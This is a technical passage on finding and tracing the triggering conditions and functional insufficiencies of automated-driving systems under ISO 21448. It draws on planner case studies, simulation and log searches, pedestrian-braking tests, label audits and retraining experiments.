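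A scene ontology, which starts from the surroundings instead of the vehicle, is an ordered description of what can appear in a driving scene and how the items relate. A common version has six layers: the road, roadside structures such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages. Developers go through the layers and ask whether each item or combination could disturb a sensor, a prediction or a plan. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since twenty factors with three values each give almost 3.5 billion scenes. Covering every pair of values means covering only 1,710 combinations, but this can miss a failure that needs three factors together.

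### A trajectory planner as a test case

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied seven of the analyses that ISO 21448 suggests to a planner for German motorways that uses model predictive control (MPC). Every 50 milliseconds, the planner uses fresh data to calculate the best trajectory for the next six seconds that satisfies constraints such as keeping clear of other vehicles. They numbered the triggering conditions up to 40 and the insufficiencies up to 14.

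Some of these are gaps in the specification. For example, German drivers must leave a corridor for ambulances in a traffic jam, but the planner had no rule for this. Others concern the trajectory calculation. If the car ahead reverses towards a stationary vehicle, there may be no trajectory that satisfies all the constraints.

One condition follows from simple arithmetic. A planner that looks T seconds ahead can stop the car within that time only if

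v ≤ aT

where v is the speed and a the available braking. At 130 km/h, the top speed in the planner's ODD, six seconds are enough if the car can brake at 6 m/s², which a dry road allows. But the ODD also included roads with a friction coefficient of 0.15, which is close to ice. Braking there reaches only about 1.5 m/s², and the same formula permits no more than 32 km/h. A faster car may be unable to stop for a queue that stands just beyond its planning horizon. Conrad and Schildbach therefore tied the permitted speed to the available braking and proposed excluding temperatures below 4°C from the ODD.

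Conrad and Schildbach assumed that the planner receives correct inputs, so their list leaves out errors that begin with a missed vehicle. They also planned to simulate extreme values only in pairs, such as the strongest crosswind on the most steeply banked road, because there were too many combinations to simulate them all. These pairs remain candidate triggering conditions until someone runs the large simulation study they call for. They knew of no specific triggering condition for one insufficiency, in which the program finds no trajectory although one exists.

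### Scenes that known conditions do not explain

Recordings can reveal conditions that no expert thought of. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, criticises the habit of treating an expert's safety analysis as finished when the surroundings of the vehicle keep changing. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, test the experts' list against data as follows:

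1. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the lidar case, a missed vehicle could result from occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle), truncation (part of it lies outside the sensor's view) or reflections. Weather acts on reflections through the road surface and the light.
2. A program calculates the probabilities by counting. If the training data contain 1,000 fully visible vehicles without reflections and the detector missed 20 of them, the probability of a miss in these conditions is 2%.
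3. For each vehicle in separate test data, the program looks up the probability of what actually happened. If the detector missed a fully visible vehicle, this is 2%; if it found the vehicle, 98%.
4. The program calculates a p-value, which is the share of training cases with an outcome at least as improbable. Below 5%, the outcome counts as surprising.
5. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its vehicles have surprising outcomes. In a scene with fewer than 20 vehicles, one is enough.
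6. Experts examine the flagged scenes and either propose a new condition or put the outcome down to chance. They add the new condition to the network and repeat the test. If the program now flags fewer scenes, the condition probably explains some of the misses, but the experts have the final word.

Adee and colleagues tried this on a neural-network detector for a car with four lidars on its roof, using drives mostly on European highways. The program flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough to inspect by hand. In the test for missed vehicles, the experts found at least one candidate for a new condition in 33 of the flagged scenes and none in 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions each came up 20 times, and cars loaded on a trailer came up 5 times. Another 8 cases were labelling errors, so the annotators may have been wrong rather than the detector.

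A candidate could be tested only if the data had labels for it, which ruled out the cars on trailers. Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25% in the test for misses and by about 50% in a similar test for occlusion, and the experts accepted the addition. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29%, so they rejected it. Adding road type reduced the number by 4%, which the experts called inconclusive because the data contained 863 points from urban roads and 199,645 from highways.

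The method cannot find a vehicle that both the detector and the annotators overlooked. It can also overlook a frequent cause, because a kind of miss becomes less surprising the more often it occurs in the training data. Adee and colleagues assume that rare scenes occur only in the test data, but they split a single dataset at random, so the training and test data probably both contain them. An accepted condition may also not be the real cause, and they concede that a third, unrecorded factor could explain the effect of traffic density.

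### Searching in simulation

A simulator can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. Patel and colleagues describe a typical procedure, in which developers define the ODD, list possible triggering conditions, and turn them into concrete test scenarios with pass criteria. A search program can then run a scenario, measure how close the car came to a collision, change speeds or positions in whichever direction brought it closer, and run the scenario again.

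Language models now guide some of these searches. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, 2026) uses two of them with the CARLA driving simulator. A "student" model writes scenarios in a fixed format, and a "teacher" model with stronger reasoning intervenes when the search stalls. The collision hit rate was 90.79%, the highest of the methods compared.

This is a high yield of crashes, but they may reveal few triggering conditions, since hundreds of crashes can have the same cause. Some crashes reveal no insufficiency because no driver could have avoided them, for example when a car swerves in two metres ahead. Ghazal checked for this and judged the crashes from *Teach-to-Crash* avoidable more often than those from the other methods.

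In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used language models to turn NHTSA's crash records for automated vehicles into simulator scenarios. They found failures while testing no more than 20 scenarios. Starting from real crashes keeps the search realistic, though it favours conditions that have already caused a crash. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a search for traffic-law violations by Apollo, Baidu's driving software. This can expose dangerous behaviour even when nobody is in the way, such as driving through a red light at an empty junction.

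A simulated condition is easy to document and repeat. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) stores each scene as a text file describing its layout, such as a narrow passage or hidden corner, and keeps the file with the test result as evidence for ISO 21448. Because the scenes consist of symbols on a grid, they can expose a planner's difficulty with a narrow passage but not a camera's failure in glare. More realistic simulators still include only the optical effects that their developers built in.

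### Searching driving logs with language

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can search recorded drives for conditions that might trigger wrong outputs. Waymo combined such models with fixed rules to pick rare scenes for its *WOD-E2E* dataset (2025) from logs covering millions of miles. The dataset's 11 categories include construction zones and unusual objects on the road, such as furniture.

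A public competition tests how well such searches work. According to *SMc2f* (2026), it uses 1,000 logs of 15 seconds each and 10,000 descriptions in ordinary language. An entry must decide whether the described scene occurs in a log, when it begins and ends, and which road users take part. In one approach, a language model translates the description into a short program that filters the recorded tracks of vehicles and pedestrians. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) reports that this is difficult because similar words, such as "passing" and "overtaking", can imply different conditions, and because the tracks contain missed detections and confuse one road user with another.

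The faulty tracks are the bigger problem in the search for triggering conditions. If the perception software never detected a pedestrian, the program has no track to find, so the search misses a scene it should return.

Scoring the video directly avoids this dependence on tracks but can reintroduce the same blind spot. In *nuReasoning* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rates 30-second clips from 1 to 10 for rarity and danger. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changes the recorded vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake. This works for recordings of attentive human drivers, but an automated vehicle that fails to detect a hazard keeps going, so its clip may receive a low score.

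Vision-language models can also miss the hazard. *Vision and Language* (2026) screened driving scenes with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The paper suggests that CLIP may lose small hazards when it reduces the image's resolution. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that small models' internal representation of something as basic as whether an object is present deteriorates quickly with distance. Driving detectors also have trouble with small, distant objects, so these models are a poor way to check for detector errors on such objects.

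### Records from the road

Companies that test automated vehicles in California report their disengagements every year, meaning the occasions when the driver or the system ends automated driving. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found that insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did.

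Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of test drives, a little over ten hours in total, with systems from nine brands. The videos often show the system's display, so a viewer can compare the displayed scene with the actual street. They found 71 scenarios with wrong outputs and judged 62 of them (87%) safety-critical. These 62 could have led to a collision or a dangerous situation if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently.

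From this material they derived 16 types of output insufficiency:

| Category | Types | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Wrong position of the vehicle itself; wrong map; missed object; ghost object; wrong position, orientation or size of an object; wrong object class; wrong drivable space; wrong predicted path of an object | The actual scene |
| Traffic rules | Misread sign, light, lane marking or traffic officer; breach of a rule | Traffic law |
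| Motion plan | Counter-intuitive plan; indeterminate plan; unsafe path | Human intuition |
| ODD | Wrong classification of the weather; of the road; of the traffic | The actual scene |

World-model and motion-plan errors were the most common in both the reports and the videos. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both sources are biased. Companies write the reports in varying detail, and many descriptions are ambiguous. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only when a report clearly claimed one, so the five-to-one ratio may be too high. Errors that nobody notices don't lead to a disengagement, so they are never recorded. The reports also describe the test fleets of 2021, and the proportions may differ for newer systems.

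The people who publish videos choose what to show. The 87% is also a share of the scenarios in which viewers had spotted an error, so it does not measure how often the systems make dangerous errors per kilometre. The comparison with the display is uncertain too. In one example, Fu and colleagues treat a traffic-light pole missing from the display as an insufficiency, but the software may have detected the pole without drawing it.

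Fu and colleagues classified outputs and deliberately left out triggering conditions. After a missed object is recorded, someone still has to find out whether darkness, an unusual shape or something else caused the miss. They also ran three driving systems through the same simulated scenes, and the systems often made different errors.

### A physical test of reflective clothing

A controlled test can isolate a condition that road records leave uncertain. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 car models for IIHS, an American road-safety institute. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore black clothing, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket, or white clothing. The crosswalk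 was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. American federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

With low beams, this gave 24 combinations. Two more used high beams and black clothing. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials of each, 167 in all, and the car hit the dummy in 59% of them. The Subaru Forester did so in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. With low beams, the results for the Honda and the Mazda were:

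| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, although at 20 lux the Mazda cut its speed by 84% when the same dummy wore plain black. The strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, so an expert might well have listed them as an aid to detection. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the two systems failed, but they suggest that the strips may break up the outline of the body.

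The results also show why conditions need to be tested in combination. The Honda did not slow for any clothing on unlit roads with low beams, so tests in those conditions alone could not have revealed its problem with reflective material. The same model had earned an "advanced" rating in the standard IIHS night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Subaru stopped for the strips in every trial but one, so a condition that triggers failure in one car may be harmless in another.

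The study covered only three cars, with few trials per combination, and it put the strips on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent clothing. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports tests of four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years with a dummy in fluorescent, reflective clothing, which is closer to real workwear. In daylight the clothing did not make avoidance worse. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The problem therefore persists in at least one newer model, even though the cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in 60% of night-time runs, compared with none in 2019.

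### When to stop looking

Developers can use their own records to estimate how much they have yet to find. Suppose they log every event in which the system produced a wrong output and assign a cause to each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will have a new cause is

P(new cause) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of events and N₁ the number of causes that appear exactly once. If 40 of 1,000 logged events have a cause seen only once, about 4% of future events will have a cause that is not yet in the log. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the method goes back to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

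If we pick one event at random from the log and treat it as the last, its cause does not appear among the other 999 only if it is one of the 40 causes that occurred once. The chance of picking such an event is 40 in 1,000.

A cause seen once is hardly well understood either. The general formula in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* gives the probability that the next event has a cause seen exactly k times so far:

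P(cause seen k times) ≈ (k + 1) Nₖ₊₁ / n

If 15 causes have appeared twice, another 3% of future events will have a cause seen exactly once. Developers would then have at most one example of the cause for about 7% of future events. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for deployed machine-learning systems, estimating how much of their operation falls into situations with fewer examples than developers consider necessary.

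The estimate is valid only if future events come from the same conditions as the logged ones. If the fleet moves to a city with trams, or winter begins, the 4% no longer applies. New software also changes which circumstances cause errors, so strictly speaking each update requires a new log. The events should also be independent. A car that logs the same glare twelve times in one evening adds to n without adding any causes seen only once, which makes the estimate too low. The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide causes. "Pedestrian at night" may appear fifty times, while "pedestrian with reflective strips under weak street lighting" appears once.

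The log omits errors that nobody noticed, so it may miss whole classes of causes. Even among noticed events, a low total does not rule out a particular cause. A cause that never appeared in 1,000 independent events could still account for up to 0.3% of such events, at 95% confidence.

Whether 4% is low enough depends on how often events occur and how dangerous they are. If the fleet logs one event every 5,000 kilometres, it encounters a new cause about every 125,000 kilometres. If the developers accept one crash per 100 million kilometres from situations they have overlooked, they can stop searching only if no more than 1 in 800 events with a new cause leads to a crash. They can't measure this rate for causes that are still unknown, but they can check the log for what happened when earlier causes first appeared. If several of the last hundred led to a near-collision, 1 in 800 would be hard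 to defend, and the developers would have to keep searching or restrict the ODD.

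## Tracing perception errors to their causes

A log entry such as "pedestrian missed, unlit road, 45 metres" records an output insufficiency and perhaps its triggering condition, but leaves open why the detector failed. The remedy depends on the cause. New training images do nothing for a pedestrian whom the camera never recorded, and a better camera does nothing for one whom the tracker discarded. An engineer can narrow down the cause in this order:

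1. Inspect the sensor signal and the output of each later stage.
2. Relabel the scenes in question.
3. Compare miss rates between conditions.
4. Add data for one condition and retrain.
5. Change the model.

Looking at a recording takes minutes, while retraining can take days, so the quicker checks come first. They can also reveal problems that would distort the results of later checks. For example, if annotators overlooked more pedestrians at night than by day, a comparison of the two miss rates is misleading until someone corrects the labels.

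### Finding the stage that lost the object

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors in whether an object exists, in its class, and in its state, such as its speed. The surroundings, the sensor hardware and the software can all cause these errors. The review focuses on tests of the finished object list that perception passes to planning. Such a test can show that a pedestrian is missing, but to find where the pedestrian was lost, an engineer needs internal recordings of the raw image, the detector's candidate boxes, its final detections, the fused list and the tracks. The engineer then looks for the first of these that lacks the pedestrian. Outside testers don't have these recordings, which is one reason the failures with reflective strips in the IIHS test remain unexplained.

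If people cannot find the pedestrian in the raw image either, the sensor is the limit. Darkness, glare or a dirty lens may have hidden the person, or the image may have had too few pixels. The height of an object in the image is

h = fH / Z

where h is in pixels, f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels, H the object's real height and Z its distance. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view has an f of about 1,660, so an adult of 1.7 metres at 60 metres is 47 pixels tall. Many detectors shrink the image first to save time. At a width of 768 pixels, only 19 of the 47 remain.

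To confirm a sensor limit, engineers record the same scene with a longer lens or a different sensor alongside the original. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests essential for this because it is hard to simulate how sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings. The remedy is a better sensor, an additional channel or a lower speed.

A shortage of computing time can also cause misses. In a crowded scene, the software may skip frames or limit the number of candidates it examines. Misses then rise with the processor's load, regardless of what the pedestrian looks like, and the software detects the missed pedestrian when engineers replay the recording without a time limit. The remedy is faster hardware or a smaller model.

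The next step is to check whether the detector produced a candidate box for the pedestrian. It may have produced one with confidence below the threshold, or none at all. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, separates these two failures because a lower threshold can recover only the first kind. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. One general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, missed 5.9% of them when every candidate counted, but 62% at a threshold of 0.75. Most of the pedestrians it missed at the higher threshold therefore had a candidate box, but accepting every candidate would send the planner many false detections.

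If the detector reported the pedestrian and the object list still omits them, fusion or tracking is responsible. Fusion matches camera boxes with groups of lidar points that belong to the same object. If the two sensors are misaligned by half a degree, the positions they report for an object 60 metres away differ by about half a metre. A strict matching rule may then treat one pedestrian as two unconfirmed objects and discard both. A tracker can also merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them. To test for these faults, engineers replay the recording with the annotators' boxes in place of the detector's output. If the pedestrian still disappears, they need to correct the matching rule, the time stamps or the alignment rather than retrain the detector.

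### Checking the labels

A missing label affects both training and testing. In training, the detector learns to treat a visible pedestrian as background. In testing, detecting that pedestrian counts as a false positive, and failing to detect them does not count as a miss. Inconsistent labels cause similar problems. If some annotators box half-hidden pedestrians and others do not, the detector trains on contradictory examples.

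Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers relabel four public datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, with at least 11 people judging each object's class. In the two driving datasets, the number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes (from 62,649 to 65,856) and by 60% in KITTI (from 39,597 to 63,348). Missing boxes were the most common error in both, followed by badly placed boxes. Wrong classes were rare.

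The 60% overstates how careless KITTI's annotators were, because KITTI marks some areas as "don't care" and excludes objects there from scoring, while Penquitt and colleagues counted every visible object. When they kept only errors that involved objects at least 40 pixels tall and had at least 80% support from the workers, KITTI's missing boxes fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4% of the original labels. Badly placed boxes were then more common, at 5.5%, which matters where software estimates distance from box height.

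The choice of labels changed the test scores drastically. Penquitt and colleagues left the trained detectors as they were and scored them against both sets of labels, using average precision over several overlap thresholds:

| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
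| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth of the six detectors they tested to first with corrected test labels. YOLOv8-L and RT-DETR-L had trained on KITTI's own labels and probably learned to ignore what its annotators ignored. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, had not trained on those labels. The experiment shows how labels affect a detector's measured score, but engineers would have to correct the training labels and retrain on the same images to find out how much labels affect what a detector learns.

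Relabelling everything is expensive, so engineers look for suspicious labels first. The simplest method that Penquitt and colleagues tested was also the best. It reviews the most confident detections among those that are false according to the labels. At the best setting, this found 62% of the label errors in KITTI, and 57% of the flagged cases were real errors. In Cityscapes the figures were 44% and 28%. Systematic errors call for clearer labelling rules as well as corrected boxes.

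### Comparing conditions

Once the labels are correct, engineers can compare miss rates by light, weather, distance and type of pedestrian. A much higher miss rate in one condition suggests that the data in operation differ from the training data. For instance, a car visible only by its headlights at night looks little like a car in daylight.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on ACDC, a dataset that covers bad weather and night. Compared with clear days, mAP fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 0–3% in fog.

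These figures do not isolate the effect of weather, because ACDC also differs from BDD100K in country and camera. One detector, YOLO11m, scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than on clear days (0.682). Fog doesn't make cars easier to see, so ACDC's foggy scenes are probably easier in some other respect. A clear daytime test on ACDC's own roads would have separated the effect of weather from the other differences between the datasets. The night average is also fragile, because it weights four object classes equally even though the night images contained 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score fell by 91% for trucks and 22% for cars.

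A difference between conditions can also come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the object. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the stripes help predict a pedestrian, and the detector may lose confidence when somebody crosses elsewhere. A model that has learned a shortcut typically performs well on familiar pairings of object and background and poorly on unusual ones. According to *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), researchers usually study this by training on images in which the cue and the label occur together, then testing on images in which they do not.

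*ContextShift* applies this idea to detectors by changing the surroundings while keeping the object the same. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a test with synthetic images of four vehicle types, such as pickup trucks and minivans, in four settings, such as urban and off-road. Most standard methods for resisting shortcuts failed almost completely. Placing the vehicles on other backgrounds during training worked much better. Because the models only had to name a vehicle in an artificial image, the test shows how strong a shortcut can become but not how often driving detectors rely on one. If engineers confirm a shortcut, they need training images that show the object in other surroundings, since more images of pedestrians on crossings, for example, would reinforce it.

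### Why detectors miss some pedestrians more often

Causes are also hard to separate when comparing groups of people. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. In a revised version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset, although the sample contained only 591 children among 20,115 people. The average gap was wider at night (25 percentage points, compared with 22 by day), but only about 70 of the children appeared at night, too few to establish whether the gap widens.

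The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.5 percentage points, but in the revision the average difference was 0.4 points in the other direction and not significant. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also shows that such comparisons can be unstable. On a set of real photographs, a detector did better with lighter-skinned people, but when the researchers removed photographs showing people of different skin tones together, it did better with darker-skinned people on most measures.

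Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children occupy fewer pixels. The simulations in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* support this. The detector performed worse on small bodies, but its confidence no longer depended on body size when pedestrians were near the car.

The formula for image height allows a direct test. A 1.1-metre child at 39 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 60 metres. If the detector misses both equally often at these distances, pixel height explains the gap, and more resolution should narrow it. If it still misses the child more often, the training data or the child's proportions may be responsible. In either case, a car has to detect the child at 60 metres, so the gap is still a deficiency even if size explains it.

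Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians with their legs together more often than those in mid-stride, by 6.8 percentage points on average. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from behind, by 6.3 points. Both gaps persisted among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so size alone does not explain them. The second gap is particularly worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side. Hidden hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 12 for hidden shoulders, elbows or wrists.

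Such comparisons need group labels, which are scarce. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found only one public dataset with labels for children, elderly pedestrians and wheelchair users.

### Adding data for one condition

Rare cases have little influence on training because each example changes the model only slightly. If a detector handles the few examples of a rare case in its training set but fails on new ones, this suggests that it had too few examples to learn what they have in common. If it also fails on the training examples, adding similar ones may not help, and the labels, the model or the sensor are more likely causes.

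Rarity in the data is, on its own, a poor guide to the cause of perception errors. In the data that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, pedestrians with straight elbows were three times as common as those with bent elbows, yet detectors missed the straight-elbowed pedestrians more often. Engineers therefore have to retrain the detector with additional examples to find out whether they help.

Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran a clean version of this test. Every training set contained 40,000 images, with night images replacing daytime ones, and every test took place at night:

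| Night images among the 40,000 | Night mAP | Night mAP with artificial night images added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% |

Because the total number of images was fixed, the detector didn't improve simply by seeing more of them. The first 5,000 night images produced about three quarters of the gain, so much of the original weakness at night came from missing data, not from the camera. But Xu used only one small, older detector and a single random seed, and did not report daytime scores, so the results don't show how much the detector lost by day or how far its night performance still lagged behind.

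A better sensor may not remove the need for more training data. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images, so they should work well in the dark. *eTraM* (2024), a study with roadside event cameras, found that two models trained only on daytime recordings did poorly at night. The night recordings contained kinds of noise that were absent from the daytime training data. Training on day and night recordings together raised all four scores for pedestrians and vehicles, one of them from 0.374 to 0.673.

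Artificial images make the retraining test easier to run but less conclusive. Xu's images came from a program that turns daytime pictures into night scenes, and they helped most where real night images were missing. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports mixed results with a similar approach. One detector improved, while results for the others varied, even after filtering out images with invented content. If artificial images don't help, the images may be flawed, and the detector may still lack real data. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to check this by comparing training on daytime, artificial night, mixed, and real night images, always testing on real night scenes.

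### Changing the model

If new data do not help, the way the model learns may be the cause. Training reduces the loss, a single number that adds up the errors:

L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the error on labelled object i and wᵢ its weight. In the simplest case, every weight is 1. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 parked cars behind a barrier and 100 pedestrians stepping into the lane. Cutting the average error on the cars by 0.01 lowers L by 100, as much as cutting the error on every pedestrian by 1. Training can therefore make steady progress while the dangerous cases hardly improve. Some common losses give more weight to difficult objects, but a difficult object can be harmless, such as a distant car in a side street.

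A detector trained with an unsuitable loss keeps missing pedestrians it would be dangerous to miss, even in correctly labelled training images. To confirm that the loss is the cause, engineers give those pedestrians a higher weight in it, say 10, and retrain on the same images. If the detector then misses fewer of them in new scenes too, the remedy is a loss that reflects how dangerous each miss is. If it improves only on the training images, it needs more varied examples. A higher weight can increase false alarms, and it multiplies the influence of any wrong labels among those pedestrians.

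If a different weighting does not help, engineers can try a larger network or input image. Either takes more computing time, so they have to check that the network still runs fast enough in the car.

### A case in which two causes look alike

Suppose a shuttle's detector has to find pedestrians within 60 metres. In a night test on unlit roads, it misses 200 of 500 labelled pedestrians. Annotators check the recordings and find that 10 of the 200 are posts mislabelled as people. Another 20 are invisible even in the brightened, full-size image, so the engineers treat them as a sensor problem. That leaves 170 misses among 470 pedestrians, or 36%, compared with 5% by day.

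Two explanations remain. Only 600 of the 60,000 pedestrians in the training set were on unlit roads at night, so the detector may have had too few such examples. But the software also shrinks the image to a width of 768 pixels, and a dim figure 19 pixels tall may no longer stand out. Either problem would cause more misses at night, at long range and in dark clothing. The daytime results don't show which explanation is right, because strong contrast may make 19 pixels sufficient by day.

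The engineers replace 3,000 daytime pedestrians in the training set with 3,000 from unlit roads at night, and retrain. If a lack of examples were the main obstacle, misses should fall sharply, but they fall only from 170 to 150. Repeating the original training with other random seeds shifts the count by about 10 either way, so even this gain is modest. The engineers then train on full-size images, once with each training set. The misses among the 470 pedestrians are now:

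| Training set | Reduced image | Full-size image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 170 | 110 |
| With 3,000 more night pedestrians | 150 | 40 |

The retraining test showed that new data alone would not solve the problem, but the data still mattered. Extra examples are of little use if the image lacks the detail that the detector has to learn from. The night examples prevented 20 misses with the reduced image and 70 with the full-size image.

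### When there is no single cause

The two changes together prevented 130 misses. If the engineers add the data first, they credit 20 to the data and 110 to the larger image. If they enlarge the image first, they credit 60 to the image and 70 to the data. Both splits are arithmetically correct. Averaging them gives 45 for the data and 85 for the image, but this is only a convention for dividing the credit and does not help the engineers choose a remedy. For that, they can use the table to see which combination comes closest to the requirement.

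Formal methods can hide this problem. Abbaspour and colleagues analyze a hands-off driving example with a cause tree, which splits a hazard into separate root causes. They trace one branch to a learning problem in perception and propose that developers set a validation target for each cause. Developers can then easily check that they have dealt with every listed cause. But in the shuttle case, 50 of the 130 prevented misses required both changes, so they belong to neither branch alone. A tree can represent such a combination only if the analysts already suspect it.

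A remedy for one weakness can also worsen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12-S further on pedestrian images. At the strict threshold of 0.75, the gap between pedestrians with their legs together and those in mid-stride narrowed from 12.6 to 6.8 percentage points, but the gap between those seen from the side and those seen from behind widened from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Engineers therefore need to repeat the comparison for every important condition after each retraining, including those the retraining was not meant to affect.

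A single miss is the hardest error to trace to a cause. Retraining with another random seed can change which pedestrians a detector misses, even if the total number of misses stays the same. After a crash, engineers may add night images to the training data, retrain the detector and find that it now detects the pedestrian in the recording. This doesn't establish that a lack of night images caused the miss, because retraining on the old data might have had the same result. Engineers could estimate how much the new images change the chance of a miss by retraining the detector several times on each dataset.

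## Tracing prediction and planning errors to their causes

A planner can choose an unsafe path even when the perception output describes every object correctly. Its training data may not have included the situation, or it may rely on a misleading cue, mispredict what another driver is about to do, or give too much weight to progress. Engineers need to rule out perception errors before looking for these causes.

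### The replay test

In a replay test, engineers rerun a recorded incident but replace perception's output with the correct position, size and speed of every object, keeping everything else the same. If the unsafe plan disappears, it depended on a perception error, and if it remains, the error lies in prediction or planning. A second replay can distinguish prediction errors from planning errors by also giving the planner the paths that other road users actually took.

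*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner that receives the true scene from the CARLA simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its failures. It solved 84% of the scenarios in Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes, while the rule-based expert it imitates solved 92%. The planner still swerved when the researchers moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, but it no longer reacted when they removed the cones and left the warning sign. The training scenes contained so few kinds of obstacle that the planner had learned to swerve for cones wherever they stood.

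Even when the planner is given the true scene, it receives only what its input format can represent. On some rural roads, the planner repeatedly hit fences because its object list had no entry for them. The remedy is a better input format, because more training on the same inputs cannot supply the missing information.

Passing the test with perfect perception is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a planner that handles perfect input may not handle the jittering positions and briefly vanishing objects that real perception reports. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) makes a similar point, that tests with perfect perception show only the upper limit of what a modular system can do. Once the planner chooses a different path from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so engineers need a simulator to continue the test.

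### How small errors grow

Many planners learn by imitating the recorded paths of an expert, either a human driver or a program. They train only on scenes that the expert reached, but on the road each scene depends on the planner's own earlier decisions. At 10 m/s, an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts the car 17 centimetres off its line after one second and almost 90 after five. Experts rarely drive that far off the line, so the planner has few examples of how to get back, and its next error is likely to be larger.

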